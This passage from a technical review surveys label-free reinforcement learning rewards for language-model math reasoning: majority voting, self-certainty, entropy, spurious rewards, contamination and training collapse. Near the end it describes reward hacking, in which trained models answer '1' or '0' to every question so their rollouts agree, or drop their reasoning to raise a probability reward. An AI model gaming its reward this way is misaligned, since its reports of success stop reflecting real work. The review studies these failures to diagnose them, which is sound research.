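Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared self-certainty with entropy and majority voting in *Co-rewarding*, while developing a method to prevent collapse. Jayalath and colleagues hadn't tested self-certainty. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 questions from MATH and, separately, on about 14,000 harder questions from DAPO. Each cell in the table gives the percentage score on MATH-500, then the average over MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024.

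| Model | Training questions | Before training | Self-certainty | Entropy | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | 72.4 / 31.2 | 80.2 / 56.9 | 80.2 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 58.6 | 82.6 / 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | 71.2 / 30.8 | 71.6 / 48.5 | 77.0 / 55.9 | 77.4 / 55.7 | 78.6 / 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 39.2 / 29.8 | 43.4 / 36.0 | 43.4 / 34.1 | 46.8 / 38.8 | 47.0 / 39.7 |
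| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 72.4 / 31.2 | 82.0 / 56.1 | 79.4 / 55.2 | 78.6 / 57.9 | 86.6 / 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | 71.2 / 30.8 | 68.4 / 39.4 | 76.6 / 53.9 | 73.4 / 46.9 | 83.6 / 60.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO | 39.2 / 29.8 | 42.4 / 34.8 | 44.0 / 33.4 | 42.8 / 35.0 | 49.4 / 40.7 |

Majority voting had a higher average than self-certainty in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.5 points. On MATH-500 alone, self-certainty did better for Qwen3-8B-Base with both sets of questions. Entropy was the best label-free reward for Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO, averaging 7 points more than majority voting, but it was the worst for the Llama model. Because the ranking varies by model, testing only one of these models could give a misleading picture of which signal is best.

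The large gains in the averages overstate the improvement in mathematics. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on MATH-500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, which has much easier problems. The model presumably could solve most of the GSM8K problems but failed to give its answers in a form the grader accepted.

The choice of training questions had a more consistent effect than the choice of signal. Moving from MATH to the harder DAPO questions raised the average score of every model trained on true answers and lowered that of every model trained without them. Majority voting was 1 to 3 points behind true answers with MATH questions and 6 to 14 points behind with DAPO questions. Shafayat and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This pattern limits how useful these signals are on hard problems, where labels are most difficult to get.

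The signals also had different side effects. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, training on MATH with majority voting lowered the Llama model's score from 57.3% to 48.0%, and training with the true answers lowered it to 47.5%. Self-certainty and entropy lowered it only to about 55%. The difference nearly disappeared when the model trained on DAPO questions, where all four rewards left the score between 53% and 56%.

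All three label-free rewards eventually led to collapse in these experiments, so the ranking may depend on when the researchers measured it. Rahman, Shen and colleagues also trained the same models with both majority voting and self-certainty in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). On math questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. On science questions, the less specialized Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed with both. Rahman and colleagues used only questions that the model had solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts, so even these runs needed the true answers to choose the questions.

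He and colleagues found a different order of stability when they varied the number of rollouts per question. With 16 or more, majority voting and entropy collapsed sooner. Self-certainty stayed stable at every setting they tried but hardly improved the model. None of these signals is therefore more stable in general, and a comparison at a single rollout count can favor one by accident.

### A trained judge against agreement

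A signal trained on labels can do much better than majority voting, though majority voting may be a strong label-free signal. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tested this in November 2026 on two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. They used six image datasets, in which the model had to name the main object without a list of options, and eight datasets of questions about subjects such as charts, tables and book covers.

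Their baseline for agreement, a method called TTRV, rewards each answer mainly by its share of the votes. Their own method adds the score of a judge, which is the same model with a small set of extra trained weights. The judge sees the image, the question and a proposed answer, and its score s is the log of the probability of "yes, this is correct" divided by the probability of "no". If f is an answer's share of the votes, its combined score is

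z = s + w log f

An answer's reward is its e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the different answers in the group. The weight w is 1 for naming objects and 1.25 for the other questions. If w is 1 and the judge gives every answer the same score, the reward equals the answer's vote share.

In one example, the correct answer is "hummingbird", but the unadapted Qwen model output "bird" in 21 of 32 responses and "hummingbird" in only 4. With w = 1, "hummingbird" gets the higher reward if the judge's yes-to-no ratio for it is more than 21/4 = 5.25 times the ratio for "bird". All 32 responses were "hummingbird" after training with the judge and "bird" after training with TTRV.

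Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained each model on 500 unlabeled questions from each set and tested it on different questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent. In the two "no training" columns, the vote and the judge choose from the same 32 responses. The trained models answer by voting over 32 new responses, without the judge.

| Model and task | Vote, no training | Judge and vote, no training | Trained on agreement | Trained on judge and vote |
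|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, naming objects | 49.4 | 61.0 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, naming objects | 35.6 | 45.1 | 28.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, other questions | 63.2 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, other questions | 65.6 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 73.5 |

The judge beat agreement both for choosing answers and as a reward. On MATH-500, the lowest-perplexity rule chose answers badly but led to a better model when used as a reward. In object naming, by contrast, training on agreement left the models 6 to 7 points below the original vote. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among Qwen's 32 responses fell from 61.5% to 36.6%.

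This is probably because the wrong answers agree with each other, as in the second version of the example with eight rollouts. The same wrong answer can also win on different questions, since "bird" can win the vote for a parrot as well as a hummingbird. A model that learns to say "bird" for one photograph is more likely to say it for the next, so these errors add up. The wrong votes on math questions that Wilson and colleagues studied did not add up in this way.

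Some of the damage depends on how the test defines a correct answer. Calling a hummingbird a "bird" is imprecise but true, and only a grader that requires the full class name counts it as wrong. But the trained model would still be less useful to someone who wants to know what kind of bird is in a photograph.

The judge also helped the models give correct answers that they had not produced before. Only 64.6% of questions about book covers had a correct answer among the original Qwen model's 32 responses, so no rule for choosing among them could have scored higher. After training with the judge, the model scored 74.3%.

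To check whether the judge's scores mattered, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki shuffled them among the answers to each question and trained Qwen again. Accuracy on book covers was 51.8%, slightly below the original vote's 52.6%, and accuracy on sketches of objects fell from 45.8% to 35.2%. The reward with shuffled scores therefore gave no benefit here, even though it still included the vote share. With the judge's real scores, removing the vote share lowered single-response accuracy by 2 to 8 points on the four sets where they tested this.

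The judge learned from labeled data (32,000 photographs for naming objects, and up to 2,000 questions from each of 15 collections for the other tasks), so this isn't a comparison between two label-free methods. Four of the eight question sets were entirely new to the judge, and it still beat the best competing method on all four, by 3 to 20 points for Qwen and 2 to 4 for InternVL. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

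A researcher with those labels could fine-tune the model on them directly. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tried this on six of Qwen's test sets, and training with the judge scored 2 to 8 points higher on five. Direct fine-tuning did slightly better on the sixth, book covers, where single responses scored 75.4% against 74.0%. The judge had trained on labeled questions from the same collection of book covers, so the model's new answers there may come more from those labels than from the unlabeled questions.

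## How much of the gain comes from the reward, and how much from the model?

When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki shuffled their judge's scores, training stopped helping, as we would expect if the gain came from the reward. But the Qwen math models that dominate this field sometimes improve even when the reward is bad. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model behind TTRL's best-known result, with random and deliberately wrong rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose by more than 20 points.

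### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues used the same algorithm and problems throughout and changed what earned a reward of 1. The model started at 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the original model | +27.1 |
| Wrong answers | A majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
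| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | +13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin toss produced most of the 27.1-point gain seen with majority voting, so that gain alone is not strong evidence for majority voting. Rewarding the true answers had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. The other rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

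The effect also depended on the model. Rewarding wrong answers or formatting clearly helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models too, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models. It worked on the Qwen models but often failed on the others. This conflicts with Zuo and colleagues' results, in which every Llama and Mistral model improved on MATH-500.

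### Why a coin toss can raise a score

Random rewards raise a response's probability as often as they lower it, so their effects should cancel. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to GRPO's clipping rule. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set amount, usually 20%, from its value when the model wrote the response, the rule blocks rewards from moving it further away but still lets them move it back.

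*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this favors likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and the rule pulls it back from either side. For a token at 0.85, the band runs from 0.68 to 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1. The token can therefore leave the band only at the bottom, and the rule can only push it up. As a result, random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

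Shao and colleagues found Python code in 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500, although nothing runs the code and the model has to predict its output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.8% to 8.2%.

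Clipping may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. When the team turned it off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, but individual runs still improved or worsened by chance. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rival account in which the clipping bias is too small to matter and strong models improve anyway, including some outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when models were trained with random rewards on strings of meaningless tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a math problem.

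### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen2.5 had already seen the tests. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. It completed six of the 30 AIME 2024 questions exactly, but none of the AIME 2025 questions.

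They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each a random expression with 5 or 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach new skills, but weaker evidence that the MATH-500 gains came from memorized answers, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways too. For example, the model may have no dormant habit that helps with them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers, but a switch to Python could produce a similar jump in the score.

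Contamination could also directly exaggerate how well majority voting works. A model that has memorized an answer will tend to repeat it, so its votes will be more accurate on an old test than on new questions. TTRL's main math results with Qwen2.5 all came from tests that Wu and colleagues flagged. Lin and colleagues' gain on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is less open to this objection because the model is older than the questions, but the gain is only about three more correct answers.

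### Format and length

A model can also lose points because it answers in the wrong format or reaches the token limit, and training can fix this without improving its mathematics. Zuo and colleagues' length data suggest that this happened in TTRL. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, and the limit was 3,072. If finished responses averaged 624 tokens from the start and the rest ran to the limit, about 70% of the original responses would have been cut off. That alone would limit accuracy to about 30%, close to the 25.9% that Zuo and colleagues measured. It would also explain why the model initially did almost as badly on the easiest problems as on the hardest.

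The prompt matters just as much. Wu and colleagues found that using Qwen's official chat template lowered the MATH-500 scores of two Qwen2.5 base models by 20 to 28 points, which means much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the models could do without the template. In their post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that even a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

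Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that some of RENT's largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models that started at or near zero because they didn't follow instructions. (It is unclear which runs they mean, since the Instruct versions of these models start at 74.4% and 83.4% on MATH-500 in their results table.) They also ran the controls that most early studies left out. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA.

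| Reward | Average accuracy, in percent |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Format only | 52.8 |
| Random | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 55.5 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 55.9 |
| Negative entropy (RENT) | 57.7 |

Random rewards therefore produced about a third as much gain as the entropy reward and nearly half as much as majority voting. The remaining 3 to 5 points are a fairer estimate of what the signals contributed to this model.

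### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied which models benefit from confidence rewards and for how long. They trained five models on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and rewarded self-certainty, low entropy or a high average log-probability. They didn't test majority voting. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent for the self-certainty and low-entropy rewards.

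| Model | Before | Self-certainty, step 20 | Self-certainty, step 80 | Entropy, step 20 | Entropy, step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 54.0 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 61.9 | collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 53.2 | 72.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 72.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 |

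Qwen2.5-3B improved briefly and then fell below its starting point, while its instruction-tuned version got worse from the start. The early improvement came entirely from better formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B answered 291 problems correctly, but only 260 of those answers were in the required format. At step 20, it answered 289 correctly, 288 of them in the required format. By step 40, it answered only 261 correctly.

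The team's explanation is that all three rewards lower the model's entropy, which makes words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" rarer. At first, this stops the model from rechecking its work unnecessarily. In one example of such rechecking, Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct answer after about 2,900 tokens, started checking it another way and hit the length limit. Later, the model fails to check its work when it should. After 80 steps of entropy training, the same model added up 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5, wrote −5 instead of −13 and gave its final answer without correcting the error.

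The Qwen3 models probably kept their gains from the entropy reward on MATH-500 because the limit of 3,072 tokens favored shorter reasoning. On AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 61.5% and then fell to 30.8% by step 80, though the drop from the peak was only about eight questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues count the Qwen3 models as base models, but the models' long, self-checking responses suggest that they had already had reasoning training.

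To test whether entropy determines which models benefit, the team blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version and trained each blend on self-certainty. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights started with an entropy of at least 0.489 and improved. The 20% blend (0.436) and the fully instruction-tuned model (0.377) barely improved. However, instruction tuning also improves formatting, so the models with lower entropy had less to gain from learning the format.

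### What predicts success with weak rewards

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles with three kinds of weak supervision: as few as eight questions, partly wrong labels, and the model's own signals. With majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains, in both mathematics and science. Self-certainty eventually failed in every setting.

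The wrong-label experiment is the most relevant to voting, because the team replaced true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced. Llama models, and Qwen on the graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. A model's tolerance for bad pseudo-labels therefore depends on what it learned before reinforcement learning.

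The best warning sign of a small gain was a training reward that reached its maximum quickly. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on eight math questions with true answers, its reward climbed for about 300 updates and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's reward leveled off after 55 updates, and its score rose by 10.8 points. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. But according to a judge model, the reasoning behind Llama's correct answers often didn't support them, which suggests that Llama was memorizing answers.

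Rahman and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 solutions with full reasoning. Majority-vote training now improved its scores, while the standard Instruct version gained nothing. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not work. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison between model families, because the architecture stayed the same. The approach still needs labels at an earlier stage, since the team kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer.

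### Gains that are harder to explain away

Some results can't be explained by a Qwen base model that formats its answers badly and has already seen the test questions. TTRL added 17.5 points to the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which had already learned to reason at length. In Wu and colleagues' test, its Llama base model could not complete any of the AIME 2024 questions when given the first 60% of each, although the training that turned it into the DeepSeek model may have included them. RENT raised Mistral-7B-Instruct from 38.1% to 49.2% on GSM8K's separate test questions, while the format reward reached 39.3%. For translation and summarization, swapping the preferred and rejected replies made training worse, so it mattered there too which replies the signal favored.

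Intuitor's 7-point gain on MATH-500 with OLMo-2-7B-SFT may come from the model writing less code. Shao and colleagues found that this model wrote code in 98% of its responses, although it was more accurate without it. When they rewarded any boxed answer without Python, correct or not, the model improved by 8.9 points. The model's public training data helps to rule out contamination as the cause of Intuitor's gain, but it doesn't rule out a drop in code use.

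### Controls for a credible study

Two extra training runs, one with random rewards and one with a format reward, would do much to separate the reward's contribution to the gain from the model's. Both need the same settings and stopping rule as the main run, and several random seeds, because random rewards can help or hurt by chance. Methods that pick a pseudo-label or pseudo-reference also need a run with random picks, since training the model to match a chosen answer can help even when that answer is chosen at random.

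The baseline should be the best score the model can reach before training, given a few prompts, some worked examples and enough tokens to finish. Researchers should also report how many responses hit the token limit and how many correct answers were in the wrong format, before and after training. Improved formatting is useful, but a better prompt may achieve it without training.

The test questions should be newer than the model or freshly generated, and separate from the training questions. At least one model should come from outside the Qwen family, and at least one should already follow instructions well. AIME supplies only 30 new questions a year, too few to detect the 3-to-5-point differences that remained after Prabhudesai and colleagues' controls.

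## Why does long training on these signals make models worse?

Even gains that would pass these controls tend to disappear if training goes on long enough. The signals measure how much a model's answers agree or how confident it is, and at first both correlate with correctness. But training raises agreement and confidence on every question, including those the model gets wrong. He et al. worked out how this happens on a single question and ran training long enough to see models get worse. Their theorem doesn't explain the worst cases, in which a model gives the same answer to every question. These cases seem to depend on how training on one question affects the others.

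### What one update does to the majority answer

The derivation starts from a standard training objective of maximizing the average reward minus b times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy. A known formula gives the best policy for this objective by multiplying the reference probability of each response by e^(r/b), where r is the response's reward, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

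With a majority vote, r is either 1 or 0. The update therefore multiplies the probability of every response that gives the majority answer by e^(1/b) and leaves the others alone until the rescaling. If the majority answer had a total probability of p, its new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/b).

Suppose b = 1 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.40, or odds of 0.67. The first update multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72), which gives 1.81, or a probability of 0.64. If each updated policy becomes the reference for the next update, the probability rises to 0.83 after the second update and 0.93 after the third.

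This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If it is right, accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the correct answer started at 30%, the correct answer falls to about 3.5%, half of the remaining 7%.

He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if that answer stays the same throughout training and each update makes at least some minimum fraction of the ideal progress. (Real training takes a single gradient step per round, which makes only part of the ideal progress.) With ideal updates, the remaining gap to 1 is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/b) each round. In the limit, the model gives only responses that end in the first majority answer, in the same proportions as before training.

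They tested this on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per step. On all four, the majority answer was the same after 50 steps as at the start, and its share of the rollouts had risen from between 7% and 15% to more than 98%. The first assumption is much less safe with the eight rollouts of an ordinary run. An answer with a probability of 13% is missing from about a third of groups of eight, so the vote must often go to a different answer.

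The derivation also replaces the reference policy after every round. If the original model stayed the reference, a penalty with b = 1 would keep the probability of the answer in the example at 0.64 permanently. In practice, the penalty is either absent or far too weak to prevent collapse. The main runs by He and colleagues had no penalty, and adding one with a weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Under the formula, an answer's odds can still grow by a factor of e^200 at that weight.

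### What the theorem can't explain

The theorem also limits how much damage sharpening can do. Accuracy on each training question ends at 100% if the original model's majority answer was right and at zero if it was wrong, so average accuracy ends at the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. In mathematics, this is usually higher than the accuracy of a single response.

Average accuracy can still rise and then fall a little during training, because the model sharpens its answers faster on some questions than on others. Suppose the most common answer is correct on one question, with probability 0.60, and wrong on two others, where it has probability 0.30 and the correct answer has 0.25. With b = 1, average accuracy goes from 37% to 38%, then to 36%, and finally to 33%. But a model whose majority votes were often right can't fall to zero accuracy this way.

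In an extreme experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, took the majority vote once, and made 1,024 updates with those same rollouts and rewards. The model's agreement with the original votes reached 100%, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the training questions, but something other than separate sharpening must have ruined the model's answers to new questions.

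Training on a single problem fits the theorem much better. He and colleagues did 25 runs that each trained on one problem, and only three answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the problem whose answer changed from right to wrong, the rollout with the highest reward kept switching between correct and incorrect.

### Sharpening with confidence rewards

Confidence rewards fit the same formula with a different r. For the average log-probability, the ideal update changes the probability π(y) of a response y with T tokens to

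π′(y) ∝ π(y) × π(y)^(1/(bT))

Suppose two responses both have 100 tokens, one is twice as probable as the other, and b = 0.01. The exponent 1/(bT) is then 1, so each update squares both probabilities before rescaling. The ratio between them goes from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. The factor multiplying the odds grows with each update because a response gets more reward as it becomes more probable, whereas with a majority vote the factor stays the same.

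When the reward is sequence probability, the update multiplies π(y) by e^(π(y)/b). EMPO rewards each rollout with its cluster's share of the group, so the exponent is that share divided by b. In both cases, the outputs or clusters that are already most probable gain the most.

He et al. give only a proof sketch for these rewards. It relies on the condition that a more probable response always gets a higher reward. Sequence probability meets this condition by definition, but the average log-probability per token may not when responses differ in length. In the earlier comparison of a 10-token rollout with a 100-token one, the short rollout was 18 times as probable but had the lower average log-probability.

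Self-certainty doesn't meet the condition either, as the team acknowledges. It measures how peaked the model's distributions are, and a response can score well even if the model was unlikely to write it. The team argues that self-certainty still pushes the model toward peaked distributions, which is reasonable, but they don't prove convergence.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, using 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. They compared majority voting with the true answers and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 responses per question.

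At first, training with majority-vote rewards worked as well as training with the true answers on all three tests, or slightly better. As training continued, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell. The model's entropy also fell faster than it did when training with the true answers.

The team then tried to prevent the decline by varying the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the batch size per update and the KL penalty for five different rewards, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Combining the most stable settings for a longer run postponed the collapse to about step 1,000, roughly four passes through the data. They concluded that this decline may be a fundamental limitation of these rewards.

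How soon training fails depends heavily on the model. With majority voting on the same problems, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of correct rewards was close to zero by step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of similar size that had already learned to reason at length, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout the run. This run doesn't show that collapse is inevitable, though the model might have collapsed with more training.

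The share of correct rewards can approach zero only if nearly all the rollouts agree on wrong answers. So by step 200, Qwen2.5-1.5B had lost the "Lucky Hit" protection that scattered mistakes provide.

Shafayat and colleagues reported the same rise and fall in May 2025, ten months earlier. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), uses the same reward as TTRL, with 32 rollouts per question. Only rollouts with a readable answer count in the vote, and SRT drops a question if no rollout has one.

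When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the DAPO problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply. The same happened on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the data. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger and newer model, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH throughout training.

In the DAPO run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the drop in accuracy coincided with a sudden jump in the model's reward and in its KL divergence from the original model. The jump suggests that the model had found a single way to get a high reward on many questions at once. If its answers to thousands of questions had sharpened separately, each at its own speed, the change would more likely have been gradual.

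### How each reward fails

The five rewards don't all fail in the same way. He et al. tuned the settings for each reward separately and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for one pass through the DAPO problems.

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline | The reward depends on the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the wording |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | Moving away from a uniform distribution is a weaker push than raising probability directly |
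| Sequence probability | Ever shorter responses | Each extra token lowers the product |
| Average log-probability | Repetition | Predictable tokens raise the average |
| Negative entropy | Repetition | Predictable tokens lower the average entropy |

The short responses and the repetition come from the length biases described earlier. When the reward is sequence probability, a two-token guess at 0.5 per token scores 0.25, while a careful 200-token solution at 0.98 per token scores only 0.018, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning.

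Lu and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both saw models collapse when trained with self-certainty as the reward, so the slow decline seen with this reward is not a general result. Which reward lasts longest seems to depend on the model and the training settings.

### One answer for every question

Majority voting may decline slowly, but it can end in a more complete failure than repetition. After 1,200 steps of SRT on the DAPO problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 1 to every prompt. One problem was to count the perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The original model had begun with a sensible plan for solving it. After training, its entire response was the word "espionage", a dash and a 1 in a box. (The correct answer is 8.)

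The text around the answer was essentially random, the opposite of what an entropy reward produces. A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so the model loses no reward for writing nonsense as long as every rollout reaches the same answer.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every prompt, because its rollouts then always agree. Answering every prompt correctly would earn the same reward, but always answering "1" is much easier to learn than solving competition math problems. They suspect that harder questions make the shortcut easier by comparison, which would explain why the model collapsed sooner on DAPO than on MATH.

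Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on 1,024 science questions. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 regardless of the question.

One question was how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another was about the maximum speed of a wheel turning against friction. The model derived the right formula but again answered 0. Both responses got the full reward of 1 because all the other rollouts had also answered 0.

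In these two examples, the model could still solve the problem, but its final answer no longer depended on the solution. A grader that read the reasoning would have detected that it contradicted the answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had warned of almost this outcome, giving the example of a model that outputs 0 for all math problems.

Once a model reaches this state, the vote can't bring it back, because unanimous rollouts provide no training signal.

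Sharpening on separate questions doesn't explain this outcome either. The original model is unlikely to have favored 0 for the sucrose question, or 1 for thousands of unrelated math problems. The majority answer must have changed on many questions during training, but the theorem assumes it never changes.

### How questions pull each other into collapse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that models get worse because all questions share the same weights. Some changes to a model, such as a stronger preference for short answers or for a particular number, affect every answer in the same direction. Training on any question can strengthen such a preference, and the effects add up across questions.

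The mathematical version has N questions, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on question i are

z_i = u_i + λv

The parameter u_i affects only question i, while v affects every question, and λ sets how strongly v does so. One pass through the data updates each u_i once and v once for each of the N questions, so with ten times as many questions, v gets ten times as many updates before the model has settled on an answer to each question.

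These changes needn't add up to anything. If half the questions favor + and half favor −, their effects on v cancel. Ding shows that this balance is unstable while the model is still uncertain. With a vote over three rollouts, the average push on a question is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. Two questions with p = 0.60 and p = 0.40 give pushes of +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. Now suppose random noise moves v slightly, so the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.45. The pushes are then +0.068 and −0.025. Their sum is positive, so v keeps moving in the same direction and both questions drift toward +.

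When the model is confident in its answers, the result is the opposite. If the probabilities move from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.92 and 0.12, the pushes are +0.062 and −0.080, and their sum moves v back. The behavior switches when the model gives its preferred answer a probability of about 0.79.

The outcome depends on a race. Training on each question gradually makes the model confident enough to resist the shared push, but while it is uncertain, the shared push keeps growing. More questions mean that each one takes longer to settle. Ding derives an approximate number of questions above which the shared push wins:

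N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62 for each preferred answer, the threshold was about 536 questions. Accuracy stayed near its initial level with fewer questions, but with more, every question ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to chance, even though the initial majority answer was correct on 80% of the questions. Doubling λ lowers the threshold to about a quarter of its previous value.

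Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network that reads six digits and decides whether the first three add up to more than the last three. After some initial training with labels, the network learned from majority votes alone. It collapsed more often when the training set was larger and when it started out less confident.

A second version of the network took its output for the original digits and subtracted its output for the same digits with the two halves swapped. Any change that pushed all inputs toward the same answer then canceled out, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added back an adjustable preference shared by all inputs, the collapses returned, and nearly every run failed once the preference was strong enough. Removing and restoring the shared preference changed the outcome, which is good evidence that it causes the collapse in this network.

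The theory is much less successful at predicting individual cases. Forecasts based on measurements of the initial network were right about collapse in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting it. One confident network that the theory said would almost never collapse did so in 17 of 42 runs. Part of the problem is that the theory treats the links between questions as fixed, but they change during training.

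Nobody has yet removed a shared preference from a full-size language model in the same way, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for those models. It fits two observations by He and colleagues. Training with majority voting was stable with 128 or fewer questions and collapsed with 512 or more. Base models, which start with higher entropy, collapsed sooner than fine-tuned versions from the same family.

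The same shared weights probably explain why these rewards help at first, when the vote's errors mostly cancel across questions. But Wilson and colleagues found a small shared component in those errors, which may be harmless over their 26 training steps yet dominate after several hundred.

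## What delays or prevents the collapse?

If the damage builds up across questions that share the same weights, as Ding's simulations suggest, the simplest remedy is to train on fewer questions. Other remedies are to count the votes more carefully, take the label from a second source, or reward variety. Many of these delay the collapse, and some have prevented it for as long as anyone has trained with them. But a model can't learn that its favorite answer is wrong from a reward that only measures how much it favors that answer, and few of the remedies add any other information.

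### Fewer questions and gentler settings

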